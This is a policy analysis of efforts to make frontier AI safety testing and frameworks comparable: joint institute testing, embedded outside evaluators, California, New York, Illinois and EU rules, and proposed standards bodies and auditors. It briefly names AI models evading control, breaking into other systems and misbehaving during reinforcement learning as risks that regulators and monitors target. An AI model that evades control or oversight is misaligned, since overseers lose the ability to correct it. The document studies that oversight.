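Frequent replacement of tests lowers the cost of moving to a common protocol. In the earlier four-company example, each company paid 30 to switch and gained 12 for every other company that switched. If a company has to build a new test anyway, building a shared one might add only 10 to the cost. Two companies could then switch together for a net gain of 2 each, without waiting for the other two.

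FASB and the IASB both had to replace their loan-loss rules, and they still wrote different ones. AI companies could likewise miss the chance to agree on a common test each time they replace an old one.

Outsiders can't directly count how often companies revise private tests, so there is less evidence about them than about the frameworks. Public evidence suggests that particular tests are not entrenched. A long series of results is probably more durable, as is the practice of letting each company decide how to test its own models.

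### What governments learned by testing together

Government institutes have tested the same models together to find out how much the choice of method affects results. An international network of these institutes began work in November 2024. Its first joint exercise, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering from a given text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. The institutes chose these subjects mainly to learn how to test together, so the exercise did not check for catastrophic risks.

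Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered five areas, including privacy and violent crime. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers, and the AI judge's reliability varied. A judge that misses harmful answers in Telugu would make a model look safer in Telugu than it is, even if every laboratory used the same prompts. The participants concluded that they needed better instructions for the human and AI judges and translations that fit each culture.

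A third exercise in 2025 tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. The institutes chose to focus on problems of method rather than on comparing the models. This was sensible, but the exercises therefore offer little evidence about whether governments could agree on a pass mark when a company's product depended on it. The first two exercises also used models whose weights anyone can download, which avoided the arguments about access that arise with the most capable models.

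### Shared software, separate settings

Evaluation software has become more widely shared than the tests themselves. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a free program for building and running evaluations. It separates the tasks, the way a model attempts them and the scoring, so a laboratory can reuse someone else's tasks with its own tools. It also saves a log of each attempt, which makes it simple to convert between the 30% and 83% figures.

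METR has released Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and reported in June that at least one government unit was using it. Hawk runs tests written for Inspect. This is a small network effect, because each new tool that works with Inspect gives laboratories another reason to write their tests for it.

If one of these programs becomes hard to replace, it might even help harmonization, because laboratories that use the same software can easily exchange tests. But they can still choose different harnesses, pass marks and numbers of attempts, much as two companies can use the same bookkeeping software and different depreciation methods.

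NIST, the American standards agency, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. It sets out good practice for choosing a test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover other kinds of evaluation, such as laboratory trials with human novices. If companies followed it, readers could at least see more easily why two results differed.

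### Inside Anthropic and inside OpenAI

Since August 2026, companies have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. This could make results more comparable if the same people ran the same tests at each company and published what they found. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something close to this, but each has negotiated its own terms.

Anthropic's terms for independent evaluators changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR. Anthropic then had the right to veto publication, though it did not remove anything. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that a METR team would get what it called employee-like access.

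OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the four have described their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with its assessors |
|---|---|---|
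| Staff and time | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, data and documents for each assignment |
| Control over publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions |
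| Unreleased models | No general ban announced | Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Can evaluators say how redactions affected them? | Yes | Yes |

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who are not on an approved list. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

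METR works at both companies but has studied different questions at each. At Anthropic, it studied how much AI was speeding up research across the company. At OpenAI, its first assignment is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR can set its own priorities within that run. Both questions are useful, but readers can't compare the companies using answers to different questions. Identical contracts would not fix this unless they also gave METR the same assignment.

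Redactions can also make assessments hard to verify and compare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, a serious concern for anyone who worries that AI is already progressing too fast. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report, and on December 4 White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. If OpenAI removed a different set of facts from a similar report, nobody outside METR could compare the two assessments properly.

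Companies could also restrict where evaluators work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that one proposal in the negotiations would stop evaluators at one company from working inside another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets. METR's agreements with both companies suggest that it has not excluded whole organizations, but if it applied to individuals, the people who knew one company's methods best could not try them on its rival.

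Separate terms have some advantages. OpenAI probably would not have let four organizations in this year if they had all needed to agree on one contract with Anthropic first, and six weeks of limited access may teach people which rules are worth standardizing. But a common exercise is clearly possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk from AI agents at all four over the same month. METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The newer arrangements go deeper at particular companies but give up some of this breadth.

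Evaluators have started to standardize how they report their working conditions. Transluce plans to describe its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to see which had less access or lost more evidence to redactions. This resembles the policy that American accountants proposed in 1932, under which companies would disclose their accounting methods but would not have to use the same ones. Disclosure by evaluators would make differences between two assessments easier to notice, but readers would still lack the evidence to correct for them.

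## Do the new laws fix company frameworks in place or bring them together?

The first laws on frontier safety frameworks also rely heavily on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leave most of the content to the company. The European Union prescribes more of the content. These laws could bring frameworks closer together, because companies now write them for the same regulators. They could also give each company's text legal force before anyone has agreed on a common one.

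### Ten topics and no thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, release decisions, outside assessment, security for model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

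SB 53 requires companies to consider catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. California has therefore set a common minimum for the harms a framework must address, but it leaves the thresholds and tests to each company.

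A company can change its framework at any time without approval, but it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If it breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a framework promises six weeks of outside testing before each release, and the company wants to release a model after two. Releasing it anyway would break the law. But on a literal reading, the company could amend the framework to require two weeks, release the model, and publish its reasons within 30 days. A court might hold the company to the last version it published, but the company could then publish the amended version before the release. SB 53 therefore lets a company withdraw a promise fairly easily if it does so openly, although breaking one quietly is risky. American companies in the 1930s could similarly change accounting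 methods if they disclosed the change.

### New York and Illinois copy the text

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York soon used it as one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with lawmakers on a rewrite, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The final version instead uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York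 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same ten topics, revenue limit, definition of catastrophic risk and 30-day rule as California's law. Lawmakers also copied one of California's opening declarations, which describes the state as "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research".

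New York could harmonize its rules with little disruption because its law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. No company had yet had to comply with the original version and no official had been enforcing it, so this was about the best time to make the change.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law to use the same core template. Parts of the act take effect in January 2027, but it doesn't require companies to publish and follow a framework until January 2028.

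The later laws also add to the template. New York requires companies to describe the ten topics "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could eventually decide how much detail is enough. Illinois requires an independent audit every year from 2028, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final text left them out.

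An Illinois auditor will see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the company or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company has to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has a framework on the ten topics and follows it. If one company promises to stop at a low level of danger and another at a high one, both can pass. Illinois tells auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not include an agreed way to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

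### Europe prescribes more of the content

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that offer the most advanced models in Europe. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that gives these companies a recognized way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code is much more specific about frameworks than the American laws.

A company that signs it must define risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The company must justify its choice of tiers, describe the safeguards each one would require, and allow a safety margin for errors such as weak testing. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges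 the risks acceptable.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Required content | The company's approach to ten topics | The same topics "in detail" | The same topics as California | Measurable tiers, safeguards for each, safety margins, forecasts and reasons |
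| After a change | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Keep a changelog and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
| Regular check | The company's own yearly review | Same | Yearly review and independent audit | The company's own yearly check of whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, under the AI Act |

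The code requires signatories to address four kinds of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for developers, lists them as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattack risk, but as a signatory the company needs a measurable one in whatever document it uses for Europe.

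OpenAI offers the best evidence so far that regulation can narrow a difference between companies. Its own framework no longer covers persuasion, but its legal document has tiers for harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so the European code is probably the reason for those tiers.

The code still lets each company decide where its tiers begin. In METR's sample framework, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe this threshold and that developers can choose another. If one company used METR's threshold and another chose forty hours, a model that could solve twenty-hour problems half the time would reach the tier at the first company but not at the second. Both frameworks could satisfy the code, provided each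 company could justify its choice.

### Who signed, and who enforces it

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act where it applies to them, but they have to show their compliance in another way.

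Meta's refusal resembles the fourth sign of entrenchment, in which parties seek exemptions from a common rule. But it is weak evidence of high switching costs, because Meta complained about legal uncertainty and the code's scope, not about having to replace its tests.

The Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. Its powers are much stronger than those of the American states. It can demand access to a model, require safeguards, or make a company withdraw a model from the European market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). A company with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

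The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and it may rarely go further. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that a trade association for small technology companies complained of Europe's silence after an autonomous AI intrusion only days before the new powers began. Quiet talks could still help harmonization, because the same officials discuss the same duties with every major signatory. But outsiders would have trouble learning what the officials accepted as good enough.

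### Can one framework satisfy both systems?

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and Europe, and named it as the company's official framework under SB 53. METR's sample text also combines the two, with a key showing the source of each part, although METR warns that the sample may not fully comply. California's ten topics are so general that a company writing a framework for Europe will cover most of them anyway.

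The two systems still differ in whom and what they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model needs the extra safety measures if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the code's drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the AI Act's threshold and urged the Commission to update it.

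California can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, and OpenAI's framework for California includes promises that it probably made because of European rules. If OpenAI broke one of them, California might be able to fine it even though SB 53 never required the promise. European rules could therefore gain some force in the United States, but companies would also have a reason to keep a separate framework for California, with fewer promises, instead of using one document for both places.

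Mutual recognition would avoid this problem. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a company comply by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, provided the company has a safety protocol similar to the one Illinois would require. SB 315 does not include this option.

### Do the laws reward vague promises?

Enforcing rules that companies write for themselves gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one company promises to give its model at least ten attempts at every biology task, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both stop after three attempts, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to copy the second. Over time, frameworks might become more alike by becoming vaguer, and a vague framework would have the same legal standing as a precise one.

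Anthropic loosened its policy a month after SB 53 took effect, which seems to fit this prediction. The law may have contributed, but it was probably not the main reason, because the company had been moving in that direction since almost a year before California passed the law and handles its legal duties in a separate document.

OpenAI's use of two documents is better evidence of a problem. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Since OpenAI named the other document as its official framework, California presumably can't fine it just for breaking one of those extra promises. SB 53 does ban materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI can't safely claim to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it. Even so, OpenAI's most demanding promises have weaker legal backing than the ones it wrote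 to meet the legal minimum.

OpenAI and Anthropic use separate documents to comply with the law, so they can keep changing their original frameworks, which matter most to them. The law has therefore not fixed those frameworks in place, but keeping them outside the law also makes them easier to abandon.

The fines are too small to explain much. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under SB 53's main duties. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt more, and gives it some reason to write them cautiously. New York's demand for detail pushes the other way. The Illinois audits might too, since an auditor can't do much with a promise to test "appropriately" and has to recommend improvements where a company falls short. The EU's requirement of measurable tiers is the most direct remedy, because it limits how vague the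 text can be.

### Does disclosure produce the evidence for a later standard?

The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which thresholds and tests should be compulsory. If a state had required the quick biology tests of 2023, companies would still have to run them even though their models have outgrown them. When companies publish their different approaches, regulators can see which ones work before choosing what to require.

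In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lead writer Scott Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence in the meantime, because companies have to disclose how they manage risks and governments can check their claims.

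But the Carnegie report also warns that California's first decisions about implementation will shape how it manages risk for years. One such decision is how detailed a framework must be. If officials accept thin descriptions in the first few years, companies will build their procedures around them and may resist a stricter reading later. The disclosure argument therefore works only if the state uses its early influence to get useful information. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its ability to test and assess models, and that SB 53 should not be the state's final measure.

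The evidence from the first year is limited. California's public reports on safety incidents start in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. These reports will contain anonymized totals, so they may show which kinds of accident are common but not which company's framework works best. Companies also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the state keeps these confidential. State officials may learn a lot from them, but outside researchers will have to rely mostly on what companies publish.

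The published documents are useful for comparing companies' promises but less useful for comparing their models. Researchers had already scored twelve frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and companies must now also explain material changes to their frameworks and, when they release a model, summarize their risk assessments. California's lawmakers wrote that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but they standardized only the topics and let each company choose its own measurements. Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make them easier to collect but won't make scores from different tests comparable.

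The EU's AI Office is better placed to compare companies. It receives unredacted frameworks from all the signatories, and a report on each model that explains why the company thinks the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgment. If the office finds one company's cyber tier much looser than the others', it can raise this in its talks or use its formal powers.

The first year supports the case for disclosure more than the fear of entrenchment, because companies have kept changing their frameworks and the EU has filled some gaps between them. Disclosure can help produce a common standard, but someone still has to compare the results and require companies to use the better methods. The three state laws don't clearly assign that job to anyone.

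### What federal action would change

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on government testing of AI models keeps that testing voluntary. It doesn't require companies to change their frameworks, although a company could add the government's tests to its framework. If several companies did, they would have part of a shared evaluation protocol, but any of them could later drop it.

Three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none had become law by December 4. They would affect company frameworks in different ways:

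- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would probably keep writing their own thresholds, with a regulator able to step in.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company's own threshold could still stop a release, but could no longer be enough to permit one.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see how different companies apply similar promises.

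None of the three would override stronger state laws, so companies might have to maintain a state framework alongside the federal rules. Illinois, however, would let a company comply with SB 315 by following federal rules, if those rules are at least as strict on incident reporting and independent audits and address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. California and New York would accept federal rules only in place of their incident reporting requirements, and would still require each company to publish its own framework.

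## Who could set and enforce a common safety standard?

The three state laws don't designate anyone to compare the companies' methods and require the better ones. American accounting took 41 years to go from George May's 1932 proposal to a full-time board backed by a regulator. AI has several candidates for the job, and three of the leading companies favor one that does not exist yet.

### Five tests from the accounting record

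The history of accounting suggests five tests for a body that would set a common safety standard:

1. Legal recognition. American companies could often get around the profession's boards until the SEC said it would treat practices contrary to FASB's standards as having no authoritative support.

2. Independent funding. FASB depended partly on donations from the companies and audit firms that worked under its rules until Congress made listed companies pay a fee in 2002.

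3. Open procedure. Outsiders can find faults that the writers miss, as European banks did with the international hedging rules.

4. Power to remove options. Companies that adopted IFRS tended to keep their old national methods wherever the standards allowed a choice.

5. Separate enforcement. Investors gained from IFRS mainly where national authorities also tightened their checks on companies' accounts.

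These tests rest on a few cases, and a body can pass most of them and still be overruled. In 1978 the SEC overruled FASB on how to account for dry wells, even though FASB had the SEC's recognition and an open procedure. The funding test also needs to be applied with care, because FASB's money still comes from companies that follow its rules, although no company can stop paying because it dislikes a decision.

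### How the planned authority lost its federal oversight

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. AI companies would fund the body, which could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

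Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

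The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in discussions before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

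According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or who could join. It had discussed several well-known people for the top jobs, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

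### What FINRA can do because it answers to the SEC

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The brokerage industry pays for it and the SEC supervises it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that FINRA expels generally loses its business. FINRA can also fine firms and bar individuals from the industry. The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, which gives brokers some protection against a body that their competitors help to run.

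Without the law and the SEC, a broker that disliked a ruling could leave the body that issued it. Under the current plan, an AI company could likewise resign from the authority and release a model that the authority had found too dangerous. Losing its certificate might drive away some customers, but it probably wouldn't put the company out of business. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet set out the authority's enforcement powers.

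The lack of federal oversight is also a problem for Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown. Rivals that privately agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, and government supervision would make such an agreement easier to defend.

State law could still give the authority's standards some legal force. If a company wrote them into the framework it files under California's SB 53, the state could fine the company for ignoring them. But the company could remove them by publishing a new framework and its reasons for the change.

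### The other candidates

The industry already has one body of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, lists its aims as advancing safety research, evaluations and benchmarks, and building a public library of solutions. The forum can spread good methods but can't make members use them. Three of its four founders now want a second body with a larger role in testing and auditing, which suggests they consider the forum too weak for this job.

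The US government's candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies and helps develop voluntary standards. Its name may change again, because on September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Some members of the group planning the new authority doubt that CAISI has the resources to test frontier models properly. They want to add tests to CAISI's, but have not settled how the new authority and CAISI would divide the work.

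Britain's AI Security Institute has done some of the most useful technical work toward shared methods, including the free testing software Inspect. It can publish good practice and test models that companies give it access to, but no British law lets it require tests or block a model's release.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage AI, and outside firms certify that companies meet it. A certificate shows that a company has a process for handling risks, but not that its models passed a particular test.

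Standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC could have the most legal weight. Under the AI Act, if a company follows a standard that the European Commission has accepted, regulators presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. Companies can use the code of practice for frontier models to show compliance only until such a standard exists. But the two bodies have mostly worked on standards for other AI products, such as systems that screen job applicants, and they missed their original 2025 deadline for those.

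| Candidate | Legal recognition | Independent funding | Open procedure | Power to remove options | Separate enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | None | Unlikely, if AI companies pay as Hassabis proposed | Undecided | Only over companies that agree | Certified auditors, but no known penalties |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | No, members pay | Mainly for members | No | None |
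| CAISI | A government body, but its standards are voluntary | Yes, public money | Yes, for draft guidance | No | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government body, without an AI law behind it | Yes, public money | Partly, through published methods | No | None |
| ISO | Only where a law or contract refers to a standard | Mostly, through national bodies and sales | Yes, national bodies vote | In the text, but use is voluntary | Outside certifiers, without fines |
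| CEN and CENELEC | Yes, once the Commission accepts a standard | Partly, through public money and members | Yes, but slow | In the text, but companies can comply in other ways | Yes, through the Commission's AI Office for frontier models |

No candidate passes all five tests. The European arrangement comes closest in its formal design, because CEN and CENELEC would write the standard, while the Commission would decide whether to accept it and enforce the law behind it. But the procedure takes years, which makes it poorly suited to safety tests that new models can make obsolete within months.

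For now, the AI Office also has to work with definitions that companies partly wrote. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible. This would help officials compare companies, much as May's policy of disclosure helped investors, but companies could still choose any option.

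### What six companies promised in September

On September 29, the White House got Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign an agreement much looser than Bessent's plan. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but the published text is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

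*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

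Large companies already handle their accounts in almost exactly this way. The *Audit Committee Guide* (2026), by the New York law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, explains that a listed company's audit committee monitors its internal controls, internal auditors and outside auditor. But Congress, the SEC, the stock exchanges and an audit regulator impose those duties, while the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism.

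It also had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What is common to all six | What each company still decides |
|---|---|
| Monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for models that break into other systems | Its thresholds and tests |
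| An internal safety team by December 31, 2026 | The team's size and powers |
| An external auditor by December 31, 2026 | Which auditor, what it may see and when it finishes |
| Minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027 | What those standards require |
| Oversight by an independent board committee, which should aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | Whether a problem is serious enough to delay a release |

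The companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need standards for the controls it will assess. An auditor that starts early could help improve those standards, but it might then be judging its own advice.

Even with standards in place, each auditor would check a company against that company's own standards, so two companies could get equally good reports for very different work, as with the Illinois audits.

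The accord seems to have been easy to sign because it lets signatories such as Meta keep control of their tests and thresholds. Meta had refused to join the European code, which requires measurable risk tiers, and Zuckerberg had reportedly argued against a standards body. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so more of the content could become common later. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

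*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the joint commitment as a path toward self-regulation but noted that other questions remained unanswered. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce the risks.

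### Why auditors need a standard of their own

The basic argument for outside evaluation is that a company judging its own model has a large financial stake in the result. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like accounting firms, investigating safety protocols and checking that companies obey the law.

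A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with US GAAP or IFRS and follows detailed rules about how much evidence to collect. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of those accounting standards or evidence rules, so one auditor might spend four months inside a company with access to its models while another spends a week reading documents. Both audits would probably meet the accord's December deadline, and a company in a hurry has good reason to prefer the shorter one.

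A body that sets audit standards could prevent this by defining the minimum access, time and expertise for an audit. It could also certify auditors and decertify those that are too lenient with their clients. Until 2002, the American accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards and its firms reviewed one another's work. That year, after Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, which had campaigned for stricter accounting rules in the 1960s, so a good reputation is probably not enough to keep an auditor strict.

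The planned authority would fill a gap by certifying AI auditors, but the companies that founded it would then have influence over who may audit them. Overlapping roles could also create conflicts of interest. For example, the working group considered Beth Barnes, the head of METR, as a scientific adviser. Barnes knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but METR would be an obvious candidate for certification.

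People disagree about how much it matters who pays an auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares company-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the firms that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. The warning is fair, but companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still find those audits useful. Much of the difference seems to be that an audit regulator can inspect a lenient auditor's work and punish the audit firm. AI companies also pay for their audits, but no such regulator oversees the auditors.

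It is also unclear what a certificate should cover. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A standard that named particular tests would soon be out of date, while rules on an auditor's access, independence and reporting could last longer. Those rules would make audits more trustworthy, but companies' results would stay hard to compare until the tests were also similar.

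### Capture, smaller developers and other countries

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with these companies, and its framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI assessed, so it has its own reasons to resist. His objection still deserves an answer, because a company that helps write a test can choose one its own models pass.

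Hassabis says that testing frontier models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power, and he expects that most of the money would have to come from industry. To limit industry influence, FINRA gives public governors more board seats than industry governors. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that this is probably not enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too. It proposes letting companies pay for shared testing tools but not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

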